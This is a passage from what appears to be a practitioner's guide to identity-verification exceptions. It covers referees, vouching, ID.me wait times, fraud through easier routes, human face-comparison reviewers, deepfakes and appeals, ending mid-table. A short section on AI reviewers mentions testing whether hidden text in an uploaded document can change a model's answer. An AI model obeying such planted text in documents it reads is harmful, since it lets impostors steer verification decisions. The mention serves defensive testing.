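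A social worker might act as an "applicant reference" for a man who lives in a shelter and has lost his documents. She can vouch for his identity, a single detail such as his date of birth, or a circumstance such as homelessness. Her statement helps establish who he is, but the standard does not cover using it to prove that he qualifies for a benefit. The provider must first verify her identity to at least the level he needs, record their relationship and explain her legal liability. If the risk justifies it, the provider and the relying service can also ask for proof of the relationship, such as her professional certification.

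Verifying the person who vouches for an applicant makes abuse harder, but it also makes vouching harder to use, because someone without documents may mostly know people who would fail the same check. A service that accepts vouching should therefore work with shelters, clinics and advice centres whose staff can pass the check, so that applicants do not have to find a suitable person alone.

In an **attended video** session, the applicant speaks to a trained agent or referee and must stay in view during every step. The provider must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between their face and the camera, because these make a forged video easier to detect. A referee can also accept explanations and extra documents that the software could not consider. Video works well for someone whose name has changed, but it does little for someone who lacks a camera or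 a reliable connection.

At the middle assurance level, an applicant who sees an agent in person must prove ownership of only her strongest piece of evidence, while a remote applicant must prove ownership of every piece she presents. Someone with a good photo licence and a weaker second document may therefore find it easier to pass in person. An unattended kiosk solves the problem of a bad phone, but its software may still fail on a face that the remote check failed on.

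At the middle assurance level, a provider can replace the face comparison with a code sent to a postal address taken from the applicant's document and validated with an authoritative source. The code has at least six digits and is valid for up to 21 days within the contiguous United States. Temoshok and colleagues recommend considering this option when face comparison fails or the applicant has limited access to technology. The applicant doesn't need a camera but does need a document and a secure letterbox, and the process is slow for someone waiting for rent money.

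Applicants may need to switch routes partway through. A provider can issue a continuation code that links the unfinished online application to a later visit, so the applicant does not have to start again. The provider can also let applicants bring a process assistant, such as an interpreter, who helps with communication but takes no part in the decision.

### A surname that changed after marriage

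Suppose a woman marries, changes her surname from Hill to Novak and applies for unemployment benefit a month later. She has already replaced her driving licence. The software accepts the new licence, matches her face to it and confirms its details with the motor vehicle department. However, the record linked to her Social Security number still has the surname Hill, so her application fails even though her first name and date of birth match.

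The provider can help her without revealing which detail failed. The failure page could tell every applicant that a referee is available and list the documents to bring, including proof of any change of name. She could then book a video call instead of taking more selfies.

The referee compares her face with the licence and reviews the earlier check results. Because the records only partly match, the standard requires the referee to examine evidence for the new surname. The provider must already have a policy specifying what evidence may count, and a marriage certificate is an obvious choice. The referee checks its authenticity as far as the document allows.

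The certificate proves less than it may appear to. It shows that someone called Hill married someone called Novak, and an impostor may be able to obtain a copy. It usually has no photograph, so it cannot show that the woman on the call is the bride. The referee has to connect the evidence in steps:

1. Her face matches the licence in the name of Novak.
2. The motor vehicle department confirms that it issued that licence.
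3. The certificate connects Novak to Hill.
4. The first name, date of birth and Social Security number connect her to the record in the name of Hill.

If all four steps hold, the referee has good reason to accept her. If the certificate showed a different date of birth, the third step would fail, and the referee should ask for more evidence before deciding. If she had lost the certificate, her husband could vouch for the change of name once the provider had verified him. But he could also know her details and open her post, so a careful referee would give more weight to a certified copy from the registry.

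The referee records the decision, and the provider sends the usual notice. The provider should also tell the benefit agency that she went through the exception process. Someone still has to update the old record, or she may fail again at the next service that checks it.

### What happened when ID.me used video calls

The largest test of trusted referees came during the pandemic, when US states hired the company ID.me to check the identities of people claiming unemployment benefit. In a letter to two House committees, ID.me (2022) reported that it had verified nearly 10 million of these claimants between March 2020 and February 2022. Across all its clients, 85 to 90% of the people it verified used the automated route, and it sent the rest to a video call with a referee. It had verified more than 4.3 million people by video.

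These shares cover only successful applicants, so they leave out anyone who gave up. They also include failures at steps other than the face match. According to ID.me, those who needed a referee included people with no credit history, Americans living abroad and people who had recently changed their names.

If the example service sent 10 to 15% of its applicants to a referee, it would hold 1 to 1.5 million sessions a year. If each session took 15 minutes, the service would need about 170 to 250 referees. Providers that budget for only a few difficult cases are likely to be badly understaffed.

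ID.me was. Its ID.me waiting-time records give the average time between an applicant uploading all her documents and reaching a referee.

| State unemployment agency | January 2021 | April 2021 | July 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 252 minutes | 281 minutes | 3 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Florida | 134 minutes | 249 minutes | 2 minutes | 93 minutes |
| North Dakota | 174 minutes | 575 minutes | 3 minutes | 89 minutes |
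| New Jersey | No figure | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Mississippi | No figure | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

The averages exclude both the people who abandoned the queue before reaching a referee and the time that applicants spent finding and uploading documents. ID.me told the committees that only a referee could refuse an applicant, so it never refused anyone just because the software failed to match a face. An applicant who gives up after four hours has not been formally refused, but still receives no benefit.

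*Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports the House committees' finding that average waits reached four hours or more in 14 of 21 states in April 2021. The committees also found that ID.me had stopped letting applicants book appointments because it decided they were "hindering efficiency". These findings come from a political investigation that relied heavily on the company's own records, not from an audit of individual cases. An agent may handle more calls when the next applicant is always waiting, but the applicant then has to keep a phone or a library computer free for hours.

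The committee chairs attributed New Jersey's short waits to a second contractor that checked people in person. They said the state's six-minute average was much shorter than any other state's, but Mississippi's was one minute in the same month, and New Jersey's had reached 95 minutes by January 2022. An in-person option is still valuable for people without a device, and it may well have reduced the queue, although the waiting times do not establish that it did.

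A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that ID.me regretted the long waits, and said they were temporary and caused by historic fraud. ID.me cut California's average wait from 281 minutes to 3 within three months, but the state had also had long waits the previous winter, and they returned in January 2022. A relying service should judge its provider on the worst month, because many people need the benefit at once when claims surge.

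### Completion and cost

ID.me's early work in Florida and Georgia shows more fully how many people complete an alternative route. Both states had blocked claims they suspected were fraudulent, then invited the claimants to verify their identities with ID.me.

| State | Claimants invited | Share who tried | Share of those who passed | Share of everyone invited who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | About 52,000 | 26% | 86% | 22% |
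| Georgia | About 78,000 | 24% | At least 74% | At least 18% |

The route worked for about 25,000 people, and ID.me presents the results as a success, but about three-quarters of those invited never tried it. Many may have been impostors who knew they would fail. Others may have missed the message, lacked a phone or given up on the benefit. The figures don't separate these groups, so they don't measure how much fraud the route stopped or how many honest people remained unverified. A service could learn more by contacting a random sample of non-respondents by post and telephone.

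Cost is harder to establish. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that ID.me received nearly $45 million from at least 25 state agencies. The company verified nearly 10 million claimants, which works out to about $4.50 each. This figure is rough because the two totals may not cover exactly the same work, and it is a poor guide to the price of a referee because it averages cheap automated checks with much more expensive calls.

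According to ID.me, its government clients paid only when someone passed or logged in, which gave it a reason to help applicants succeed. But if an automated check and a long video call earn the same fee, the provider profits most from easy cases and least from the people who need a referee. It also earns nothing when it refuses an impostor. An agency could pay separately for each completed session, whatever the result, and set a limit on waiting times.

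ID.me began offering in-person checks through a partner in November 2021, but each agency had to buy the service. In a second letter, ID.me (2022) reported that from May 2022 California claimants could go straight to a referee without first failing the automated check. According to a guide from the accountancy firm Hands Accounting, users can now choose a short video call, an extended call if they lack standard documents, or an in-person visit where the relying service offers one.

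Not every state gave a good alternative to people who could not complete the identity check. Hantz found that 24 state workforce agencies used contractors with face recognition. Some let these people apply by post or telephone, or visit a local office. Others denied the benefit and left the claimant to start a formal dispute. The inspector general recommended a timely, accessible, non-digital alternative. MeriTalk reports that the Labor Department promised to press states to find and fix unequal access.

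Oregon paused automated verification and checked for unequal access by comparing how often different demographic groups completed the process after referral to the contractor. Completion rates differed between some groups. The study could not show why, but Oregon used the results to contact claimants and design remedies. Its approach is worth copying because it counts everyone referred to the contractor, including those who never finished.

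Arkansas began testing Login.gov, the US government's own sign-in service, for unemployment claims as a digital alternative to the state's in-person checks. In March 2023 the Labor Department expanded the trial to include in-person checks with the US Postal Service. Applicants who use a post office don't need a good camera, but they still need documents and a way to get there. The department was still evaluating the trial when Hantz described it, and planned to extend it to more states.

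### Fraud through the easier route

Impostors who fail the automated check have an incentive to try an easier one. Under the retry assumptions above, 43,560 genuine applicants and about 99,980 impostors would still be unverified at the example service after one retry. If all of them asked for a referee, about seven in ten would be impostors.

Most of those impostors would probably avoid a live conversation, but the ones who came would be better prepared. If all of them came and referees accepted 2%, about 2,000 would get through, compared with 10 through the automated face comparison. Even if forged licences let another 100 through the main route, it would still be far safer than the exception route.

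Under the NIST standard, providers must assess the risks of each route, add suitable fraud controls and design the routes to give comparable assurance overall. Referees don't have to repeat the same checks, so a provider can make up for a weaker check with a different one. At the example service, a code sent to a validated address might stop 95% of the impostors whom referees would otherwise accept. That would reduce the number of impostors accepted from 2,000 to about 100, close to the number who get through the main route.

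The calculation works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. A stranger who fools a referee may still have no access to the victim's post, but a sister who looks like the victim, knows her history and lives at the same address could pass both checks. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that relatives and close associates can intercept mailed codes. A service that expects this kind of fraud should use another control, such as a notice to a phone number the victim has had for years.

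Fraud can enter through an exception route in several other ways:

- Someone may present forged supporting documents, which referees see less often than licences.
- A false reference may vouch for an impostor.
- A criminal may coach or coerce a genuine person into verifying herself.
- A member of staff may help an impostor.

The standard includes a control for each of these risks. It requires referees to learn the signs of forgery, distress and coercion, and it requires providers to give them a way to flag suspicious cases. In an in-person session, the agent should be able to flag a case without alerting anyone in the room. References have to prove their own identities, so investigators have someone to question later. The controls against staff collusion also cover referees.

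None of this fully resolves the conflict. The standard that requires comparable assurance also states that handling exceptions means accepting some risk. Someone who lost every document in a fire can't provide as much evidence as someone with a passport, however skilled the referee. Requiring equal evidence from both would exclude the person who lost everything, but accepting less gives impostors a reason to claim the same loss.

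Temoshok and colleagues suggest limiting the damage that a wrongly accepted applicant could do. The provider tells the relying service that an applicant came through the exception process, and the service can then monitor the account more closely or restrict what it can do. A benefit agency might pay the first month's benefit but require another check before anyone changes the bank details. This is better than refusing the applicant, provided the restrictions end. Otherwise, people with disabilities or unusual documents could remain under suspicion for years because the standard process could not verify them.

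Fraud controls can also make a service dismiss honest people's complaints. In a message to Oregon officials, ID.me warned that fraudsters might complain to politicians or the media, or claim that the system was broken and that they badly needed the benefit. Some fraudsters no doubt do this, but a genuine claimant stuck in the queue would say the same things. The company also assured Oregon that it never blocked legitimate users, but in its 2022 letter to Congress it acknowledged that a legitimate user might be unable to meet the NIST requirements. A service that treats complaints as evidence of fraud will have trouble finding such users, so it should check a complainant's documents before deciding whether the complaint is genuine.

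## Setting up case review so that reviewers catch errors

The outcome of a case review depends on who the reviewer is and what the service shows them. At the example service, three reviewers could handle the 49,550 applications a year that score between 55 and 60. Researchers have tested most of the choices in setting up such a team, but usually with members of the public who compared faces and had no other evidence.

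### Choosing reviewers

People differ widely in how well they compare faces, and years in the job did not make the Sydney passport officers better at it. A service should therefore test candidates for reviewer jobs and pick the best. Researchers call the most able people super-recognisers. One common cut-off is a score more than two standard deviations above average on a face memory test, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*.

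For *Selecting police super-recognisers*, researchers tested more than 1,600 Australian police officers and chose 38 for further tests. Super-recognisers outscored ordinary participants by 20 to 25 percentage points on average, and matched forensic specialists at comparing faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers got 97% of difficult pairs of faces right, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. With so few super-recognisers, their lead over the examiners could be due to chance. In *Solving the Border Control Problem*, Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016) also tested seven super-recognisers, who beat a control group on tasks that resembled border checks.

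A service that selected reviewers as strictly as the police study did would have to test about 42 people for each one it chose, or about 126 to find three. A smaller provider could test its current staff and give the face comparisons to those who do best.

Reviewers also have to make good use of the software's answer. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 volunteers judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with answers from a simulated system. The volunteers knew that the system was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3% with the system's help, and 15 people got all 40 assisted pairs right. The researchers suggest that some people may be especially suited to this work, but luck could explain many of the perfect scores. Someone whose true accuracy is 95% has a 13% chance of getting all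 40 pairs right, and only 9% of the volunteers did so. A service should use a longer test, or repeat it, before concluding that it has found exceptional reviewers.

Candidates' opinions of their own ability are of little use, because confidence was unrelated to performance. The 130 volunteers who trusted the system improved more with its help than the 30 who did not. But on the pairs that the system got wrong, the trusting group's accuracy fell from 78% to 53% when they saw its answer, while the other group's fell from 79% to 67%. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor hiring tool. A better test is to have candidates work with software that sometimes makes mistakes and count how many they catch.

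### Training and testing them

Temoshok and colleagues require providers to train and test anyone who compares faces, retest them every year and retrain those who need it. Training must reflect realistic attacks, such as impersonation by the victim's twin, relative or lookalike. For remote sessions, the provider must supply resources for accurate comparison, such as high-quality video, high-definition monitors and image analysis software. The same rules apply when a person reviews a failed automated face comparison.

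Staff who inspect documents need separate training in layouts, security features and signs of tampering. They must be retested every year or whenever a significant new threat appears. Before signing a contract, a relying service should ask to see how the provider trains and tests its staff.

The standard sets numerical limits for software but no pass mark for reviewers. A service can calculate its own pass mark from the cost of each type of error. At the costs used earlier, reviewing every refusal is worthwhile only if reviewers accept fewer than about 8% of the impostors they see. A reviewer who accepts 15% of lookalikes in a test should therefore not do this work.

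Meeting the training requirement does not guarantee that reviewers will be more accurate. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* evaluated online and half-day courses of the kind government agencies use, with 132 novices and 204 real trainees. Accuracy did not improve significantly in any of the six comparisons made before and after training.

Training in where to look has done better. When forensic examiners rated how similar two faces were feature by feature, their ratings of the ears and of marks such as scars and moles best predicted whether the pictures showed the same person. Novices undervalued these features. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* reports that a course teaching novices to compare these features raised their accuracy by 6%, almost half of the examiners' advantage. Other attempts have had less success:

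- A module of five and a half minutes on looking for rare features helped novices to compare fingerprints but not faces, according to *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*.
- *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* cites an experiment in which people rated 11 features before deciding. They became better at recognising two pictures of one person, but no better at noticing two different people.

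A service should teach reviewers to compare ears and facial marks, since the course is cheap, but it should expect modest gains. Hair often covers the ears in a licence portrait, and a small print may not show a mole. Selecting reviewers who are good at comparing faces is likely to improve accuracy much more.

### What reviewers should see first

Many review screens show the software's answer from the start. A natural remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement first. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested this arrangement with 129 people. Each person saw 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. When the faces disappeared, the participant answered "same" or "different" and said whether the answer was definite, probable or a guess. The screen then showed a simulated system's answer, and the participant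 gave a final one without seeing the faces again. The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs (92.3%), and the researchers had told participants so.

| Experiment | People | People alone | People shown the system's answer | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| Carragher and colleagues, earlier data | 101 | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues, main experiment | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

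In all three experiments, the system made people more accurate, but they still made more mistakes than the system did alone, nearly three times as many in Hua and colleagues' experiment. Judging from the published figures, when a participant was wrong and the system was right, the participant kept the wrong answer about half the time.

On the six pairs that the system got wrong, participants were less accurate after seeing its answer. They abandoned a correct first answer in 138 of 774 judgements. People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had called theirs definite.

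Asking the reviewer for a first judgement records what she thought before the software influenced her, though she may still give way to it later. If she changes her mind, the service can seek more evidence instead of accepting her second answer.

Showing the software's decision only after the reviewer has made a first judgement doesn't help if she can already guess that decision. A reviewer whose queue contains only refused applicants knows the software's decision before she opens a case. The service has to mix in some applications that the software accepted to keep her first judgement independent.

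These experiments also don't settle how well people judge borderline cases. The researchers created the system's errors largely from pairs that scored close to a real algorithm's threshold, so they resemble the cases in a review band. In Carragher and colleagues' main experiment, people judging alone got 78% of those pairs right. Hua and colleagues used a harder test, and their figures imply that participants got fewer than half right even before they saw the system's wrong answer. A service should test its reviewers on its own borderline cases before relying on their judgments.

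If reviewers see the software's result, a score seems to be better than a verdict. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested a real algorithm that correctly judged all 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people. One group of 54 people saw the algorithm's similarity score and its threshold, while another 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became better at telling the pairs apart, by about the same amount, though nobody got every pair right. But those who saw only the verdict leaned further towards "match", which made them more likely to miss an impostor. The verdict also shifted people's confidence about as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones, whereas the score shifted it less on borderline pairs. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so differences between the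 people may explain part of the result.

Showing the score adds no expense, but it would help less in the example service's band, where every score lies between 55 and 60. A more serious problem there is that only one applicant in a thousand is an impostor. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people missed nearly half of the mismatches when one pair in ten was a mismatch, compared with a quarter when half the pairs were.

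Poor images increase the software's influence. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) showed people pairs of faces randomly labelled "same person" or "different people". Without masks, people wrongly accepted 21% of different-person pairs as matches when the label was "same person" and 16% when it was "different people". When a digital mask covered part of one face, the figures were 33% and 13%. The label's influence, measured by the change in how much resemblance people required, rose from 0.21 to 0.45. People were less accurate with masks but just as confident, so they seem not to have noticed how much they were relying on the label.

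Few applicants submit masked selfies, but glare and blur also hide parts of a face and may well have the same effect. A reviewer should be able to ask for a better picture instead of judging a bad one. In a second experiment with masked faces, the researchers told people that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The algorithm's influence on their judgements fell to 0.16 and 0.25 respectively, but those judgements were no more accurate overall. Telling reviewers how often the software errs is therefore worthwhile, but it will not make them better at comparing faces.

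### Combining two independent judgements

A reviewer who sees the software's answer before deciding makes one judgement from two sources of information. The service could instead collect the reviewer's rating and the software's score separately and combine them with a formula, such as the average of two scores from 0 to 100. If the software gives our applicant 57 and the reviewer gives her 80, the combined score is 68.5. If the software had given her 12, the same rating would produce 46. The service would have to set a new threshold for the combined score, using cases where it knows the correct answer.

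Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, studied when such averages help. Seventy-three people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, rated 84 pairs of faces, and the researchers averaged each person's ratings with an algorithm's scores. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair would be rated a likelier match than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

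| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Algorithm averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Algorithm averaged only with people of similar accuracy | 0.969 | 0.947 |

Averaging the algorithm's judgments with each person's helped overall, but for about a quarter of the people the result was worse than the algorithm alone. Averaging usually helped when the person's accuracy was within 0.092 of the algorithm's. Someone who scored 0.855 could therefore improve the results of an algorithm that scored 0.947, because the two made different mistakes.

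A service should not copy the 0.092 limit. The researchers chose it because it worked best for these 73 people, so it would probably work less well for others. A second test with 184 people gave a limit of 0.188. The algorithm in the main test also dates from 2015, and better software leaves less room for improvement and has fewer people who come close to its accuracy. A service should still measure each reviewer's accuracy before deciding how much weight to give their judgments.

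Averaging also raises a legal difficulty, because if a formula makes the decision, the reviewer may not have the authority the ICO looks for. The service could avoid this by using the combined score to identify cases that need more evidence, and leaving the decision to a person.

### How long to allow, and when to add a second reviewer

Extra time to compare two faces improves accuracy only a little. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, final accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds of viewing and 79.8% after ten. They note that people without a time limit typically decide in five or six seconds. The five minutes allowed at the example service are therefore mostly for checking the document, the records and the applicant's explanation, tasks that these experiments did not cover.

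Hua and colleagues tested whether people in a hurry accept more of the system's errors and found no statistically significant difference. With only two errors at each viewing time, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Long shifts are a clearer danger, since accuracy falls as people continue comparing faces. *Face matching in a long task* reports that enforced rest and switching desks did not prevent this decline. It seems sensible to limit the hours each reviewer spends comparing faces and give them other work for the rest of the day.

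A second reviewer can reduce errors, depending on how the service handles disagreements. Suppose every reviewer misjudges 10% of impostors and 10% of genuine applicants, and reviewers make mistakes independently of one another.

| Rule | Impostors accepted | Genuine applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two reviewers must both accept | 1% | 19% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 2.8% | 2.8% |

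Requiring two acceptances keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine applicants, whereas a third opinion reduces both errors. The gains would be smaller in practice because people tend to find the same faces difficult. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, average ratings from separate groups of people correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.93, but at only about 0.5 with the algorithm's scores for same-person pairs. Averaging hides differences between individuals, so two individual reviewers would agree less.

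Phillips and colleagues found that averaging two ratings helps most when the raters are about equally accurate, whether both are people or one is an algorithm. On their second test, individuals scored 0.796 on average, randomly assigned pairs 0.874 and the best possible pairing 0.961. The last figure is inflated because they chose the pairs using the same results.

A service can reserve second reviews for cases where the first reviewer is guessing. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people called about 26% of their first answers guesses. Those answers were right 57% of the time, compared with 74% for definite ones. If the same share of the example service's band went to a second reviewer, that would add about 12,700 reviews a year, which is less than one full-time job. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, because people defer to labels from other people as well as from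 software.

### Checking reviewers' work

A reviewer who handles 18,000 cases a year in the band will see about 18 impostors and will rarely find out which they were. The service can measure her accuracy by planting test cases with known answers among the real ones, since neither her agreement with the software nor her confidence measures it.

The tests need enough cases to be informative. A reviewer who misses 10% of lookalikes has a 12% chance of catching every one in a test of 20. With 200 lookalikes, the service could estimate her error rate to within about four percentage points. Another 200 difficult genuine pairs would let it estimate how often she refuses honest applicants. At five minutes each, the 400 cases would take about 33 hours a year, or 2% of her working time.

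The test set should include pairs that the software wrongly accepted and pairs that it wrongly rejected. Fysh and Bindemann's third group received feedback while the software was always right, and later went along with its mistakes. Feedback on cases the software got wrong may prevent this, although the experiment did not test this. Reviewers should know that the service uses test cases, but the test images must look like real submissions so that reviewers can't pick them out.

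### Forged documents and synthetic faces

Reviewers who are good at spotting fake faces may be poor at spotting fake documents. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) argues that people see faces constantly and develop a sense of what looks real, whereas few ever examine a document closely. Spotting a forged document requires knowledge of materials, printing methods and security features. Remote reviewers are at a further disadvantage because they see only a photograph of the card and cannot feel raised lettering.

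Software is not a dependable substitute for human inspection. *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tested leading forgery detectors on imitation identity cards with real people's faces and found that the detectors performed poorly on manipulated versions. Temoshok and colleagues recommend supporting remote visual inspection with automated checks, but both can miss a good forgery. Where possible, the service should check the digital signature on the document's chip or ask the issuing authority to confirm the document is genuine.

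People also miss many fake videos. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants watched clips and judged whether the speaker was the person named. They recognised 73.3% of the fakes and wrongly rejected about 12% of the genuine clips. The sample is small, and an agent on a live call can test the applicant with unpredictable requests, which viewers of a clip cannot. Even so, a video call should not be the only defence against a deepfake.

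Still images may be harder to judge. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 super-recognisers detected synthetic faces better than 381 ordinary participants. They also note that people often judge synthetic faces to be more realistic than real ones, and that earlier training programmes had mixed results. An invented face is useful mainly to someone who also forges the document. A convincing new image of a real victim is a greater threat. The title of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* states its main finding. The faces in that study belonged to celebrities, whose photographs were probably common in the image generator's training data, so an image of a private person might be less convincing.

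People may not recognise when they can't judge something reliably. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 adults judged whether images offered as evidence were real or AI-generated, and chose "unsure" in only 5.4% of 2,720 responses. An "unsure" button on the review screen is therefore not enough to identify doubtful images.

Temoshok and colleagues require agents to learn signs of manipulated video, such as delays, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone. These signs will become less useful as manipulation tools improve. The reviewer also needs technical evidence that she cannot see in the video, such as a warning that it came from a virtual camera.

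### AI models as reviewers

There is little independent evidence to support giving the reviewer's whole job to an AI model that can read images and documents. Korshunov and colleagues tested specialised forgery detectors, and *Can You Trust What You See?* compares people and AI at detecting synthetic evidence. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* describes current tools as not accurate enough to separate real from fake content. These works cover parts of the job, but none tests whether a model given a selfie, a licence, the record checks and a marriage certificate reaches the right decision about the applicant.

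A current model would not necessarily do badly, and the models are changing quickly. But good benchmark results would not be enough to show that a model performs well in service. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* calls the difference between benchmark performance and performance in service the "Reality Gap".

A provider that wants to use a model should give it the same planted cases as its human reviewers and publish both error rates. It should also check whether the model fails on the same cases as the existing software, since a model that repeats the software's mistakes adds little. The provider should also test whether text hidden in an uploaded document can change the model's answer. Even a model that passed these tests would not satisfy a law that requires a person to be involved. For now, it is safer to let a model list discrepancies for the reviewer after she has recorded her first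 judgement.

### A procedure for one referred case

The procedure below applies these findings to the applicant who scored 57 against a threshold of 60. Most of its steps have some experimental support, but nobody has tested the whole sequence in an identity service.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mix the queue | The case arrives among other referrals, some accepted applications and test cases | Judgement |
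| 2. Judge the faces | The reviewer records "same" or "different" and how sure she is, without the software's result | Experiments show that labels sway people and that independent judgements can be combined |
| 3. See the result | The screen shows the score, the threshold and the software's error rates | Experiments, though the benefits were limited |
| 4. Examine the other evidence | She checks the document, records, technical warnings and any explanation | Judgement, with training that NIST requires |
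| 5. Resolve doubt | A guess, a changed answer or a planned refusal leads to a new photograph or an independent second reviewer | Experiments support second opinions, but the choice of triggers is judgement |
| 6. Record the reason | She writes down the evidence that decided the case | Judgement, and good practice under the ICO's guidance |
| 7. Measure the reviewer | The service scores her on the test cases and retrains or reassigns her if necessary | Judgement about the method, with statistics to set the number of cases |

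The reviewer opens the case and sees only the selfie and the licence portrait. The portrait is eight years old and the selfie is badly lit, but both show the same left ear shape and a small scar above the same eyebrow. She records "probably the same", and the system locks her answer.

The screen then shows the score of 57. She also sees that the motor vehicle department has confirmed the licence details, that the document check found no tampering and that the video came from a real camera. Nothing contradicts her first judgement, so she accepts the applicant. Her note mentions the ear, the scar, the age of the portrait and the confirmed records, so that others can check her reasoning, which they couldn't do if she had written only "Looks fine".

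Suppose instead that the reviewer had first recorded "probably different". The procedure would not let her refuse the applicant on that basis alone. She would ask for a selfie in better light, and a colleague who had seen neither her answer nor the score would compare the new picture with the licence. If the colleague also saw two different people, the applicant could still offer another document or speak to a trusted referee. If the service then refused the applicant, anyone who heard the appeal would have both judgements and the reasons for them on file.

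## Handling appeals against a failed verification

By the time an applicant appeals, the software has rejected her, and perhaps a reviewer or a trusted referee has too. An appeal is therefore often her last chance to correct a mistake without going to court. Unlike case review, an appeal happens only if she starts it.

### How Uber Eats handled one courier's appeal

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in November 2019. The app later began asking couriers for selfies, which Uber compared with their profile photographs to check that nobody else was using the account. The preliminary judgment in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2022) gives his account of what followed. On the evening of 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him to say it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, it told him that he had failed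 a facial recognition check. Manjang, who is black, replied that he had not shared the account and that the algorithm appeared to be racist, and asked for a person to look at his photographs. By eleven the next morning, Uber had confirmed its decision, citing continued mismatches, and an agent had told him that nobody would phone him.

Uber later gave the tribunal a different explanation. It said that Manjang had gone through 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021, choosing software for 36 and human reviewers for the rest. He passed every automated check and failed only one human review, in December 2020, when reviewers decided that a selfie did not match his profile. Uber's rules required at least two of three specialists to agree on this decision. Four login attempts in late April 2021 then triggered the suspension, because their times and locations suggested that more than one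 person was using the account.

Uber restored his access on 16 September 2021, after 139 days, but did not tell him. It had been unable to confirm the December failure because the selfie was no longer available, for privacy reasons. Staff later recovered the picture and decided that it was dark but probably showed him.

No court has tested this account at a full hearing. Uber's records supported its claim that people, not software, had rejected the December selfie. But the tribunal saw no documents about the suspicious log-ins and no record of a failed check that matched the message of 30 April. Both sides accepted that Uber had given Manjang the wrong reasons at the time.

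Those wrong reasons also made his legal case harder. Uber's messages suggested that a computer check had failed him, so he assumed one had. Uber then asked the tribunal to dismiss the claim, arguing that no computer check had failed him. The tribunal refused and let him add a claim about human checks. A second judgment, *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2023), largely confirmed that decision. The parties settled before the final hearing, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the checks discriminated against him.

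The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the British regulator that helped fund the case, announced the settlement in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The EHRC said Uber had never given Manjang an effective way to challenge the decision. In *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, BBC News quoted Uber's response that its check "includes robust human review". But by Uber's own account, human reviewers made the original mistake, and Manjang's request for another review never reached the team that could have carried it out.

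### What NIST requires

SP 800-63-4, the main volume of NIST's identity guidelines, places duties of redress on both providers and relying services. Temoshok and colleagues require them to:

- run a documented process that everyone can use and track, with instructions that are easy to find on a public website
- make it a dedicated function with documented roles, which reviews the evidence impartially, asks for more where necessary and decides what to correct
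- have human staff available who can override the results of software that helps to handle complaints
- teach support staff how the process works and what other ways applicants have of gaining access
- protect the process against fraud, and use its findings to improve the service

The duty to let staff override software covers the results of "algorithmic support mechanisms" used in handling a complaint, such as an automated system that closes appeals. It doesn't clearly give those staff power to overturn the face comparison that the applicant is complaining about. A relying service that wants them to have this power should put it in the contract.

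The guidelines also set no deadline. They tell organisations to resolve issues "expeditiously", so a provider could argue that four months was reasonable in a difficult case. Because the provider and the relying service each need a process, each may refer an applicant to the other. The documented roles should settle which of them answers her. Uber, which these guidelines do not bind, said that confusion about which team was responsible caused part of its delay in telling Manjang the outcome.

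### From the notice to the corrected record

An appeal has nine steps, and a service can find signs of failure at each of them in its own records.

| Step | How it fails | What shows the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with a usable reason | The reason is wrong, or too vague to act on | Notices that disagree with the case file |
| A route into the process | The appeal form sits behind a login | Few appeals from people who failed at the first step |
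| Preserved evidence | The service deletes the images too early | Appeals that close because nobody can confirm what happened |
| A new reviewer | The reviewer lacks the records, or defers to the first decision | Refusals upheld in test cases with genuine applicants |
| New evidence | The applicant can only repeat the same check | Several appeals from one person with the same documents |
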